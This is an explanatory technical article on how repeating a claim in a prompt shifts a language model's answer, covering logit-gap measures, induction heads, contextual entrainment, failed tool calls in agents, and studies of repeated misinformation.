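# Does repeating a claim in a prompt change a language model's answer?

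## How a preferred answer is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its input, called the context, contains the user's prompt and any other text before the reply, such as documents from a web search. When the prompt asks a question, the model continues with an answer, which other sentences in the prompt can change. A model that answers "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital may answer "Sydney" if the prompt also states that the capital is Sydney. The answer may change after one such statement, only after fifty, or never. Researchers have studied this with a sentence copied up to a thousand times, sets of documents that make the same point, ratings of how true a statement is, and conversations in which users keep insisting on a claim. These experiments explore whether a model treats a repeated claim as more evidence, as text to copy, or as something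 familiar.

The asserted answer is the one stated as correct in the prompt's claim (here Sydney). The reference answer is the one the model gives when the claim is absent (Canberra), whether or not it is correct. The model's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to answers before the claim is added to the prompt. A flip is a change in the model's preferred answer from the reference answer to the asserted answer. The repetition count, N, is the number of times the same claim appears in the prompt.

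### From text to scores

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and updates that vector in a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from elsewhere in the context. For the token at the current position, the program computes a score for every position up to that point, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of vectors from those positions:

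output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₜ = 1

Attention only reaches backwards, so an early token's vector holds no information about what comes later in the prompt. Attention weights also have a fixed sum, so a hundred copies of a sentence take a larger share of the total than one copy would, but they don't contribute a hundred times as much.

After the last layer the program computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score for that token as the next one. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. If z(i) is the logit of token i,

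p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and starts again.

### The logit gap

Suppose that "Sydney" and "Canberra" are single tokens. The logit gap is the logit of the asserted answer minus that of the reference answer:

g = z(Sydney) − z(Canberra)

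Dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels their shared denominator and leaves p(Sydney)/p(Canberra) = exp(g). The natural logarithm of this ratio, the log-odds of the two tokens, is therefore g. If we consider only these two answers, the asserted answer has probability 1/(1 + exp(−g)). In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) measure an answer shift with the gap g because its sign shows which answer is more probable.

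Take a model whose gap is −3 without the claim, −1 after one copy and +0.5 after ten.

| Logit gap | Odds, asserted to reference | Two-way probability of the asserted answer | Answer in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 4.7% | reference |
| −1 | 0.37 | 26.9% | reference |
| +0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% | asserted |

The first copy moves the gap by 2 but doesn't change the printed answer. The next nine copies do change it, although together they move the gap by only 1.5. A move from −0.1 to +0.1 would also change the answer, while raising the probability only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

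In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare such measures for experiments that copy internal activations from one run of a model into another to find out which parts matter. Their argument also applies here. A transformer's components add their contributions together, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit gap, but the resulting change in the answer's probability depends on how large the gap already was. An increase of 2 logits can raise that probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

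The gap, which is the asserted answer's log-probability minus the reference answer's, can rise because the asserted answer gained or because the reference answer lost. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that anything that damages the model and pushes its output towards a uniform spread lowers the leading answer, which looks like progress for the one behind. In their experiments the answer behind is the correct one, while in a repetition experiment it is initially the asserted one. A thousand copies of one sentence is an unusual input and could cause this kind of damage. Checking the two log-probabilities separately helps, as does a control prompt that repeats a sentence naming neither answer. Even when the gap is positive, a third token may be more probable than both answers.

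Comparing logit differences between models also requires care. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that models often have different absolute logit scales. A shift of 2 in the logit difference multiplies the odds by about 7.4 in any model, but a model with widely spread logits may start from a much larger gap.

### Probabilities, flips and ratings

Many experiments instead report a normalised answer probability, which is the probability of one permitted answer divided by the total for all permitted answers. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), which tests how models respond to groups of web documents on yes-or-no questions, scales the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to sum to one. The result is easy to read, but it leaves out the probability given to all other tokens. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 2%, "No" 1% and other tokens 97%, the normalised probability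 of "Yes" is 67%.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), a study of small open models, shows how much normalising first-token probabilities can affect results. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed calibration error, the average distance between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from both raw and normalised probabilities. In the most extreme of 125 combinations of model, task and prompt, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. The average difference was 0.149.

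Limited access to log-probabilities also makes measurement harder. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models in the study offered no such option. Twenty tokens are enough to calculate a logit gap when both answers are among them, since a difference of log-probabilities equals a difference of logits. When an answer is missing, researchers have to estimate its probability. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability equally among the missing options and caps each share at the smallest value observed for a listed option. In repetition experiments, the asserted answer is most likely to be missing when the model is most confident in the reference answer, so the starting gap in those cases is partly a guess.

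A model's stated probability can't replace its token probabilities as a measure, because the two can differ widely. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, Karmakar and Chatterjee found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above the token probabilities for the same questions. It can also be unclear which of the two a published result reports. Naphade defines a model's belief using the probability of the "Yes" token, but a prompt in the appendix has the model write out two probabilities that sum to one.

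The flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes to the asserted one, can be measured without access to probabilities. It also comes closest to what a user would notice. But it depends heavily on the size of the gaps before the claim is added. If a claim raises the gap by 2 logits on every question, a model with gaps of −1 flips on all of them and a model with gaps of −3 flips on none, even though the claim had the same effect on both. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that measures with a threshold can hide large contributions that don't reach it and attribute the whole effect to whichever contribution crosses it.

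A related measure is the minimum number of repeats that flips the answer. Naphade calls it the flip threshold and averages it over the cases that flipped within ten documents. Leaving out the other cases can make a more effective kind of message look weaker. For example, if one kind of message flips nine out of ten questions at the first document and never flips the tenth, its average threshold is 1. If a second kind flips the same nine at the first document and the tenth question after ten documents, its average is 1.9, even though it flipped more questions. The average threshold is therefore meaningful only alongside the flip rate.

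Experiments on perceived truth ask for a rating, for example from 1 to 6, but a printed rating is coarse. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), the model graded research on a four-star scale, and two runs on the same input both printed a 3. The probabilities were 90% for three stars and 10% for four in the first run, and 82% and 18% in the second. Weighting each star value by its probability gives 3.10 and 3.18. The weighted rating shows shifts that the printed one misses, but these two runs differed even though the prompt was the same. A difference of that size between two repetition counts is therefore little evidence that repetition had an effect, unless the experimenters average over several runs.

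### Distances between whole distributions

All of these measures focus on one or two answers. Another approach compares the full set of answer probabilities with and without the added text. The persuasion score in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measures this difference in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and equals 0 when the text doesn't change the probabilities. It is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), a standard measure of how far a distribution p departs from a distribution q. Hu and colleagues use that divergence to compare next-token probabilities at different repetition counts, which is useful for checking whether the output has stopped changing. Neither measure shows the direction of the change, so a claim that makes the asserted answer less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely.

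Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, add the direction. Their Targeted Persuasion Score uses the Wasserstein distance, the lowest total cost of moving probability from one distribution until it matches another, given a price for each move. The researcher picks a target distribution, normally all the probability on the asserted answer, and computes

score = distance(prior, target) − distance(answer probabilities with the added text, target)

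A positive score means that the text brought the model closer to the target, the answer the text asserts. The basic version treats every other answer as equally far from the target, so the score is the rise in the target's probability. The version for ratings from 0 to 9 defines the distance between two ratings as the number of steps between them divided by 9. If the target is 9 and the model goes from putting all its probability on 3 to putting it all on 7, the basic score is 0, because the probability of 9 is still 0. The version for ratings gives 6/9 − 2/9, or 0.44.

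The finer measure can detect effects that don't appear in printed answers. Nguyen and colleagues put false statements about official languages in front of 500 questions to Qwen 2.5 7B and found some cases where the score was high but the greedy answer had not changed to the false one. In another test, they gave four Qwen models nine positive film reviews and one negative. The negative review had more influence at either end than in the middle, but this difference did not appear in the printed ratings. However, the method requires a finite list of possible answers, and the experiments used only the probabilities of the next token. If the asserted answer is "New Delhi" and the reference answer is "New York", both may begin with the same token, in which case the score can't show which answer is more probable.

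### When the first token is not the answer

Most probability measures rely on the first token of the reply. This works well for base models, which are trained only to continue text, when the prompt ends in a cue such as "Answer:". Models further trained to follow instructions may open with "Sure" or decline to answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the written reply. Across six instruction-following models, the two differed on 9% to 51% of questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On opinion questions, the mismatch reached 66% for the smallest Llama 2 model.

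They also found that when the instructions included a dummy question with the sample line "Answer: C", first-token scoring of the largest Llama 2 model selected C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the instructions simply asked for a letter first. The written replies were spread much more evenly. This distortion from a single irrelevant letter suggests that first-token scoring may exaggerate how much a repeated answer affects what the model finally writes. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt when the two methods disagreed.

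The problem is worse with newer models that reason before they answer than with these older ones, because the first token of a newer model's reply is often just the start of a sentence. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason step by step through science questions and graded the first character of each reply. Average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. When they searched the same replies for the final answer instead, it was 76%.

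For longer answers, Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, each computed given the tokens before it. Each extra token can only lower the sum, so they compare answers with the same number of tokens.

### What repetition ought to do

Judging whether a model responded sensibly requires a standard to compare the measured shift with, and log-odds supply a simple one. Kawada and Kellis write the final log-odds as the prior log-odds plus a shift. This holds for any model because the shift is defined as whatever the added text changed. Under Bayes' rule, the shift should equal the logarithm of how many times more likely the report is if the asserted answer is right than if the reference answer is right.

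Suppose there are two possible answers, the asserted one has a prior probability of 10%, and each source is right 80% of the time. A source is then four times as likely to report the asserted answer when that answer is right as when it is wrong, so a report adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the answer's log-odds.

- Two independent reports: −2.20 + 1.39 + 1.39 = +0.58, a probability of 64%.
- One report and an exact copy of it: −2.20 + 1.39 + 0 = −0.81, a probability of 31%.

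Reports with independent errors add up in log-odds, in any order. The copy adds nothing because it repeats the first report whichever answer is right. Reports that share only some of their errors fall between these two cases. A report can add more when there are more than two possible answers. If there are four and the source spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong ones, a report of one answer is twelve times more likely when that answer is right than when any given alternative is, so it adds 2.48 to the log-odds of that answer against each alternative.

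The standard helps interpret the curves in later experiments. In the two-answer example, if a model treated every copy as a fresh report, its gap would rise by 1.39 each time, so ten copies would take it from −2.20 to about +11.7. If it treated all the copies as one report, the gap would change only once. Levelling off after a hundred copies is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning, since a rational reader would level off after the first. The standard doesn't specify how far to believe the first statement, which depends on the source. It also applies strictly only when the repetition itself adds no information. A person who repeats a claim after a challenge may be showing confidence, which can be a reason, though usually a modest one, to move further.

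### Repeating the whole prompt

Repetition can also make a model's answers more accurate, an effect that has little to do with persuasion. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested the effect of sending the entire prompt twice, including the question. The tests ran in February and March 2025 on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with ten test set-ups for each model. When the models did not reason step by step, they did significantly better with the doubled prompt in 47 of the 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97% on a task that involved finding the 25th name in a list of 50.

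Leviathan and colleagues propose that repeating the prompt helps because each token can attend only to earlier text. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes them before it has processed the question. In the second copy, every token can draw on the full text of the first. The results fit this account. Gains were larger when the options came first, and padding the prompt with full stops to the same length brought no improvement. When the models reasoned step by step, the doubled prompt won 5 comparisons, lost 1 and tied 22, which the researchers expected because such reasoning often begins by restating the prompt. Repeating only the question seems to do very little. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 scored 63% on a set of questions with supporting text when the question appeared once or three times, and 62% when it appeared five times.

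Hu and colleagues cite the work on prompt repetition as one source of the common intuition that repeated assertions build up like evidence. That work gives the intuition little support, because a doubled prompt asserts no answer and its benefit comes from better access to the question. To isolate the effect of a claim, an experiment has to keep the question fixed and repeat only the claim. Hu and colleagues do this with prompts that contain the question once, then N identical copies of the assertion, then a short fixed ending from which they read the next-token logits.

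## A sentence repeated word for word is copied

Each repeat of a claim asserts the answer again and adds another copy of the answer's tokens to the prompt. The extra tokens alone can raise the answer's probability, because a word that has already occurred in a text is likely to occur again.

### Self-reinforcement

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), Yan, Xu and colleagues wrote the sentence "Answer is A" several times and measured the probability of "A" after the next "Answer is". In LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, the probability rose from 0.03 to almost 1 with repetition. No question came before the sentence, so there was no claim to accept or reject.

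Researchers call this the self-reinforcement effect. For a sentence s with L tokens w₁ … w_L, of which N copies already stand in the context, the measure is the average probability of the sentence's tokens if the model writes it once more:

TP(N) = (1/L) Σᵢ p(wᵢ | N copies of s, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

TP(N) rises almost without interruption as N grows. Yan and colleagues tested seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion. They used 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and a random-word generator. Ten repeats raised the probability considerably in every model. Even for the random strings, the probability rose from near zero to close to 1.

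They then replaced most of the tokens in each repeat with new random ones, so that the repeats had less in common. A single shared token was enough to start the loop. With two shared tokens next to each other, the probability rose from 0 to about 0.4 within several repeats. With other tokens between them, it reached about 0.2, and the distance hardly mattered. The effect was stronger in larger models.

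Models learn much of this copying from their training text. Yan and colleagues found that in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. A model therefore predicts its training text better if it raises the probability of words that have already occurred.

This tendency to copy can distort a model's test scores. When a prompt gives five worked examples before a multiple-choice question, the letter of the correct answer normally varies between examples. Yan and colleagues rearranged the options so that the correct answer in every example was D. LLaMA-65B's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 77.2% on questions whose answer was D and fell from 64.4% to 58.1% on the others. The examples were all still correct, and they were unrelated to the question being asked.

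### Induction heads

Part of the mechanism is well understood. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own attention weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes heads that predict token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the context.

Suppose that a prompt contains "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and ends with "The capital of Australia is". Two heads in different layers then work together:

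1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and adds a record of that token to the position's vector. The vector at "Sydney" now contains the information that "is" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "is" gives a high attention weight to positions whose vectors record a preceding "is". One of these is "Sydney".
3. The head passes on information from that position, which raises the logit of "Sydney".

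With fifty copies of the sentence there are fifty such matches, all pointing to the same token. These steps don't depend on whether the repeated text is true, or even a sentence. An experiment by Yan and colleagues fits this account. They stopped each token in LLaMA-65B from attending to the one just before it, which removes the first step, and reinforcement between neighbouring tokens became about ten times weaker.

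### Contextual entrainment

An induction head copies a token only when the text before it recurs. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found a broader effect, which they call contextual entrainment. Any token that has appeared in the context becomes more likely, even if the words before it never recur. Asked to complete "Greece is located on the continent of", Llama-3.1-8B gives "Europe". When the true sentence "Iraq is located on the continent of Asia" comes first, "Asia" becomes the most likely answer. Putting the word "Asia" alone before the question also makes that answer more likely, although "Europe" remains the most likely.

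Niu and colleagues built such prompts from 15 kinds of fact, such as capitals, currencies and the colours of fruit. They placed a related statement, an unrelated statement or one random word before each question. The logit gap here is the logit of the token from the added text minus that of the correct answer. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over all the facts, show how far this gap can move when the added text gives no good reason to change the answer.

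| Text before the question | Logit of the token it contains | Logit of the correct answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related statement | 8.94 → 13.02 | 16.72 → 17.47 | −7.78 → −4.45 |
| Unrelated statement | 3.05 → 7.96 | 16.68 → 15.45 | −13.63 → −7.49 |
| One random word | 3.19 → 7.19 | 16.69 → 15.52 | −13.50 → −8.33 |

A random word narrowed the gap to the correct answer by about 5 logits. Its probability rose roughly tenfold, but only from 0.03% to 0.35%, so counting flipped answers would have missed almost all of the effect. The related statement narrowed the gap less, partly because it also raised the correct answer's logit. But it started with a much smaller gap, so it was more likely to flip the answer. The random word's logit also rose in the four other models, by 1.4 to 4.3.

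To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues trained a set of switches, one for each attention head, to widen the gap in favour of the correct answer while turning off as few heads as possible. The search selected 2.9% to 10.7% of the heads, depending on the kind of fact. For capitals, it selected 36 of 1,024. With all heads on, a false sentence about Germany's capital had put "Berlin" and "Moscow" second and fourth among the model's answers for the capital of Nigeria. With the 36 heads off, they dropped to 53rd and 68th, and performance on other tasks changed little. But the search favours a wide gap, and turning off the heads did more than undo the distraction. Across the test questions on capitals, the correct answer led by 13.2 logits, compared with 10.8 when there was no distracting text. Five runs of the search chose sets of heads that only partly overlapped, which suggests that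 other heads can play the same role.

The effect also depends on what the added text means. Niu and colleagues found a larger effect when the added statement was false. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of false statements and random words across seven Cerebras-GPT models. A false statement that answered the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", raised the logit of its answer by 9.69 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) and by 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). For a random word, the increase grew from 0.82 to 1.97. Differences in logit scale between models can't explain these opposite trends, since they would move both figures in the same direction. The trends are good evidence that copying a word and taking up a claim are separate behaviours, although the false statement also shares its opening words with the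 question, which could lead induction heads to copy its ending.

The trend for false statements may not be general. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more likely a whole sentence becomes after it has appeared in the prompt. In newer model families, the increase grew slightly with model size when the sentence was false and shrank when it was a true statement about something else.

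Their accuracy figures give a rough idea of how much accuracy drops without any false claim. Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.4% of questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" correctly. Accuracy fell to 22.4% after the false sentence "Tokyo is part of France", but it also fell to 44.7% after "Paris is part of France", which is true and irrelevant. So for the base model, well over half of the apparent persuasion also occurs when the prompt makes no claim about Tokyo. In the version trained to follow instructions, the irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by only 6 points and the false one by 24. Instruction training therefore removed most of the drop caused by an irrelevant sentence, but the additional drop from a false one only shrank from about 22 points to 18.

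### Identical output from different mechanisms

Two runs can produce the same repeated text for different reasons. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, had the base model Pythia-1.4B continue 16,000 sentence openings with greedy decoding, and it fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They then put two copies of each looping passage in a new prompt, which made the model continue the same loop. The output was identical in both cases, so any difference had to be inside the model.

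The natural and induced loops differed in several ways. In the loops that arose naturally, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycle, and most attention heads contributed a little. In the induced loops, the probability began much lower and jumped once the passage had appeared twice. A few heads produced most of the repetition, while some reduced it. Under random sampling, once the prompt contained several cycles, an induced loop usually kept its exact wording, while a natural one tended to change into a different loop. Two heads were active in both cases, but in the natural loops they reached full strength only after about two cycles, as if the loop had by then become a pattern to copy. We therefore can't tell from a repeated answer alone which mechanism produced it.

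### The failed call that comes back

Prompts that explicitly mark the repeated text as wrong separate the effect of wording from the effect of meaning most clearly. An agent is a program in which a model writes actions, such as a call to a calendar tool, and other software carries them out and adds the results to the context. When a call fails, the context holds both the call and an error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this record makes the model less likely to write the same call again.

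The tests used six instruction-trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan made each faulty call by altering a correct one, for instance by leaving out an argument, so that the mistakes were the same for every model. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure. With greedy decoding, the models reproduced the faulty call token for token in an average of 19% of cases, compared with none before. The rate was over 40% in the two smallest models and between 0% and 3% in three others.

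To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, "Call recorded", and split the change in the call's log-probability into two parts:

copying part = log p(call | call and neutral reply in context) − log p(call | neither in context)

message part = log p(call | call and error in context) − log p(call | call and neutral reply in context)

The two parts add up to the whole change, which averaged 17.4 nats. Copying accounted for 83% of it. The message part should have been negative, but it averaged +2.8, perhaps because the error messages named the tool and its arguments again. In five of the six models, the call was slightly more likely after an error than after a message reporting success. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the error output did slightly lower the probability of the faulty program, but the effect of copying was typically about 61 times as large.

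Further variations, tested on two of the models, point the same way:

- A second failure of the same call added 3.3 nats to its log-probability. After a third, the total increase was 4.0, so the last copy contributed only 0.7.
- An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect (+0.07 nats).
- Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong lowered the log-probability by 16.4 nats. A bare note that the attempt had failed lowered it by 18.6.
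- Recording the failure of a different, similar call in place of the original lowered it by 13.7 nats, so most of the effect belongs to the particular string.

Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks. With the usual record in context, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. Deleting the failed attempt from the context raised the share to 80%. The deletion restored the context that had produced the mistake, so greedy decoding produced it again. The failed call was no longer there to copy, so these repeats had a different cause from the others.

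These models are much smaller than those behind most agents in use, and within each family the effect was smaller in the larger model. Gumaan declines to extrapolate to larger sizes. A failed call also differs from a user's claim because it appears in the part of the conversation the model writes. Still, the same design can be applied directly to repeated claims.

### Telling copying from acceptance

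A rise in the asserted answer's probability doesn't necessarily mean that the model accepted the claim. A model accepts a claim if its answer changes because of what the claim says, and copies it if the answer changes because the claim's words appear in the prompt. In both cases, the logit gap should rise with the number of repetitions, so plotting one against the other can't distinguish acceptance from copying without a control, even with the thousand copies that Hu and colleagues used. Three controls help, but each is incomplete.

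Repeating a denial can help distinguish copying from acceptance. If the prompt repeats that Sydney is not the capital of Australia, acceptance should make the answer "Sydney" less likely and copying should make it more likely. "The capital of Australia is not Sydney" puts "not" after "is", which breaks the match that an induction head would use. "It is false that the capital of Australia is Sydney" keeps the match. Suppose that fifty assertions raise the gap by 4 logits and fifty such denials raise it by 3. If the effects of wording and meaning simply add, and a denial counts as much against the answer as an assertion counts for it, the wording contributes (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 logits and the meaning (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. The assumption that denials and assertions count equally is doubtful when there are many possible answers, because ruling out one gives little information about the rest. A rise after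 a denial is still strong evidence of copying. A fall shows that meaning had an effect, but copying may have made the fall smaller.

One control is to repeat only the answer. Fifty copies of "Sydney." make no claim, so any increase they cause in the model's chance of answering "Sydney" is entrainment. This control underestimates copying because it lacks the words that an induction head would match. A sentence such as "The capital of Fiji is Sydney" restores some of those words but still makes no claim about Australia. A bare word can also carry content. For example, "Asia" before a question about continents suggests a candidate answer.

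One way to test for copying is to assert the answer in other words. "Australia's parliament sits in the city with the Harbour Bridge" points to Sydney without using the name. If the gap still rises, copying the token can't be the reason. But models can also copy meanings. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified a second kind of induction head, which carries over a whole word or name as a unit. Disabling these heads damaged translation and synonym matching but left word-for-word copying intact. Disabling the ordinary induction heads had the opposite effect in most of the four models tested. Those models could no longer copy nonsense, and they paraphrased sentences they were given to copy. A synonym or translation of the asserted answer is therefore a weak control, and experiments that repeat a claim in paraphrase call for the same caution. A description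 like the Harbour Bridge one leaves less room for copying, because the model needs another fact to work out which city it refers to.

A stronger test is to ask about a consequence of the claim. If the prompt has repeated that the capital is Sydney, the experimenter can ask which state or territory the capital is in. A model that has accepted the claim is more likely to answer "New South Wales", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The bare-answer control is still necessary, since the word "Sydney" may make "New South Wales" more likely by association alone.

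## Wrong answers repeated before easy and hard questions

Repeating a wrong answer the same number of times can change a model's answer to one question but not to another, probably in part because the model has a stronger prior for some answers than for others. The capital of Australia appears very often in training text, while the director of an obscure film may appear only a handful of times.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in 2024, in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*. Their prompt states an answer to a question repeatedly, then asks the question once more. In the running example, it would say many times that one answer is Sydney before asking for Australia's capital. They measured how the normalised probability of the correct answer changed as they repeated a wrong answer more times. The correct answer kept its probability when the model could reliably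 recall the fact, but otherwise the repeated answer became more likely than the correct one.

### Why a well-learned answer resists

Their explanation uses a simplified attention mechanism, in which an answer stored in the model's weights competes with an answer standing in the prompt. A toy version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that each copy of the claim gets one unit of attention and the rest of the prompt gets k units. N copies together then receive a share of N/(N + k). If the copies would add c logits with all the attention, and the stored answer starts with a lead of m logits, the gap is

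g(N) = −m + c · N/(N + k)

With c = 8 and k = 4, three facts of different strength behave as follows.

| Lead of the stored answer (m) | Gap, no copies | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +4.7 | +6.7 |
| 5 | −5.0 | −3.4 | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| 10 | −10.0 | −8.4 | −4.3 | −2.3 |

The model switches to the wrong answer after one copy of it for the weak fact and after seven copies for the middling fact. It never switches for the strong fact, because the correct answer's lead is larger than the total boost that the copies can give the wrong one.

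The toy model also shows why repetition looked useful as a probe. Without the claim, the reference answer has a two-way probability of 99.3% when m is 5 and more than 99.99% when m is 10. Thirty sampled answers would all agree about 82% of the time even for the weaker of these two facts, so sampling can hardly distinguish them, but repeating a wrong answer ten times can. However, the result also depends on c and k, so a claim whose wording attracts more attention may flip an answer with a higher m.

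### From sensitivity to a measure of uncertainty

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues wanted to separate two reasons a model might spread its probability over several answers. The model may lack knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), or the question may have more than one right answer (aleatoric uncertainty). Even a well-informed model should spread its probability over many cities when asked to "Name a city in Australia", so only epistemic uncertainty suggests that an answer is unreliable.

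Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, set out the method step by step before adapting it to computer programs:

1. Sample several answers to the question and record the probability of each.
2. Add each answer to the prompt in turn, ask again, and record how probable every answer has become.
3. Merge answers that mean the same thing.
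4. Compute the mutual information between the first answer and the second, which measures how much one depends on the other.

If p(a) is the probability of answer a the first time and p(b|a) the probability of b after the model has seen a, the mutual information is

I = Σ p(a) p(b|a) ln [ p(b|a) / p(b) ], where p(b) = Σ p(a) p(b|a)

The first sum runs over all pairs of answers and the second over a. Four invented cases, each with two answers, show how the measure behaves.

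| Case | Probabilities at first | After seeing an answer | I (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right answers | 50%, 50% | unchanged | 0 |
| Fact unknown | 50%, 50% | repeats the answer it saw 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| Fact known, model resists | 99%, 1% | stays with the first answer 90% of the time after seeing the second | 0.002 |
| Fact known, model gives way | 99%, 1% | repeats the second answer 90% of the time after seeing it | 0.04 |

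(In the last two rows, the first answer rises to 99.5% after the model has seen it.)

Mutual information can distinguish the first two cases. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, can't because it is the same in both. Mutual information works because someone who already knows how people answer a question learns nothing about the next person's answer from the last one. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) develops the same idea for models trained to predict pairs of answers: seeing one answer improves a calibrated model's prediction of the other only when the model lacks some information about how the question is answered. If true answers are independent of each other, the divergence of the model's joint probabilities from the true ones is at least I, so a large I proves that some of the model's probabilities are wrong.

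The assumption of independence is the weak point, because an ordinary language model learns from documents in which a later answer often agrees with an earlier one. Copying heads also add some dependence, whether or not the model knows the fact. Nor does a small I show that the model's answer is correct. A model that gives a false answer 99% of the time and sticks to it scores 0.002, the same as the model in the third row.

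The model in the last row stops giving a fact it gave 99% of the time, yet its score is only 0.04, because the method uses answers the model produced itself and it rarely produces the wrong one. The score can never exceed the entropy of the first answers, which is 0.056 here. The measure therefore doesn't support the inference that a model lacks a fact whenever someone else's repeated claim changes its answer.

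Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, applied a related test to running text. They took words that a small model was unsure about, showed it one of its own candidate words in a copy of the passage, and let it predict again. They expected the model to adopt the suggested word if its uncertainty came from missing knowledge. They labeled a word knowable if a much larger model was confident about it.

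The probe scored an AUC of 0.71 with LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 30B as the large one, compared with 0.56 for the small model's original entropy. AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe failed in the Pythia models, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.54. In a separate comparison on LLaMA, removing the marker between two documents cut the AUC from 0.68 to 0.56. This drop suggests that the probe partly measures how readily a given format triggers copying, since a probe of knowledge shouldn't depend so much on a separator.

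Sharma and David later applied the DeepMind method to programming problems and correlated the uncertainty score with the share of tests that each program passed. A useful score would give a strongly negative correlation. The original version, which merges answers by the words they share, gave −0.02 on easy problems with GPT-3.5, indistinguishable from zero. Merging programs by what they do gave −0.22. A simpler measure, the entropy over groups of equivalent programs, gave −0.56. The method was designed for short answers, so programs are a hard test for it, and Sharma and David suggest that mutual information helped little because the problems were unambiguous. It should help more with ambiguous questions, but Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that current uncertainty estimators in general perform almost randomly on them.

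### One false statement, then ten

In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) asked four models 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and kept, for each model, the ones it answered correctly. They then asked those questions again, placing a false statement before each question once, twice, five times or ten times. For example, they put "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey" before a question about who directed the film. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs. In the last column, the prompt asked for the "true and exact" answer instead of the "exact" one.

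| Model | No statement | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 10 copies, asked for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 92.1 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 81.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2 | 78.1 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 57.8 | 67.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 51.6 | 35.2 | 28.7 | 26.5 | 30.1 |
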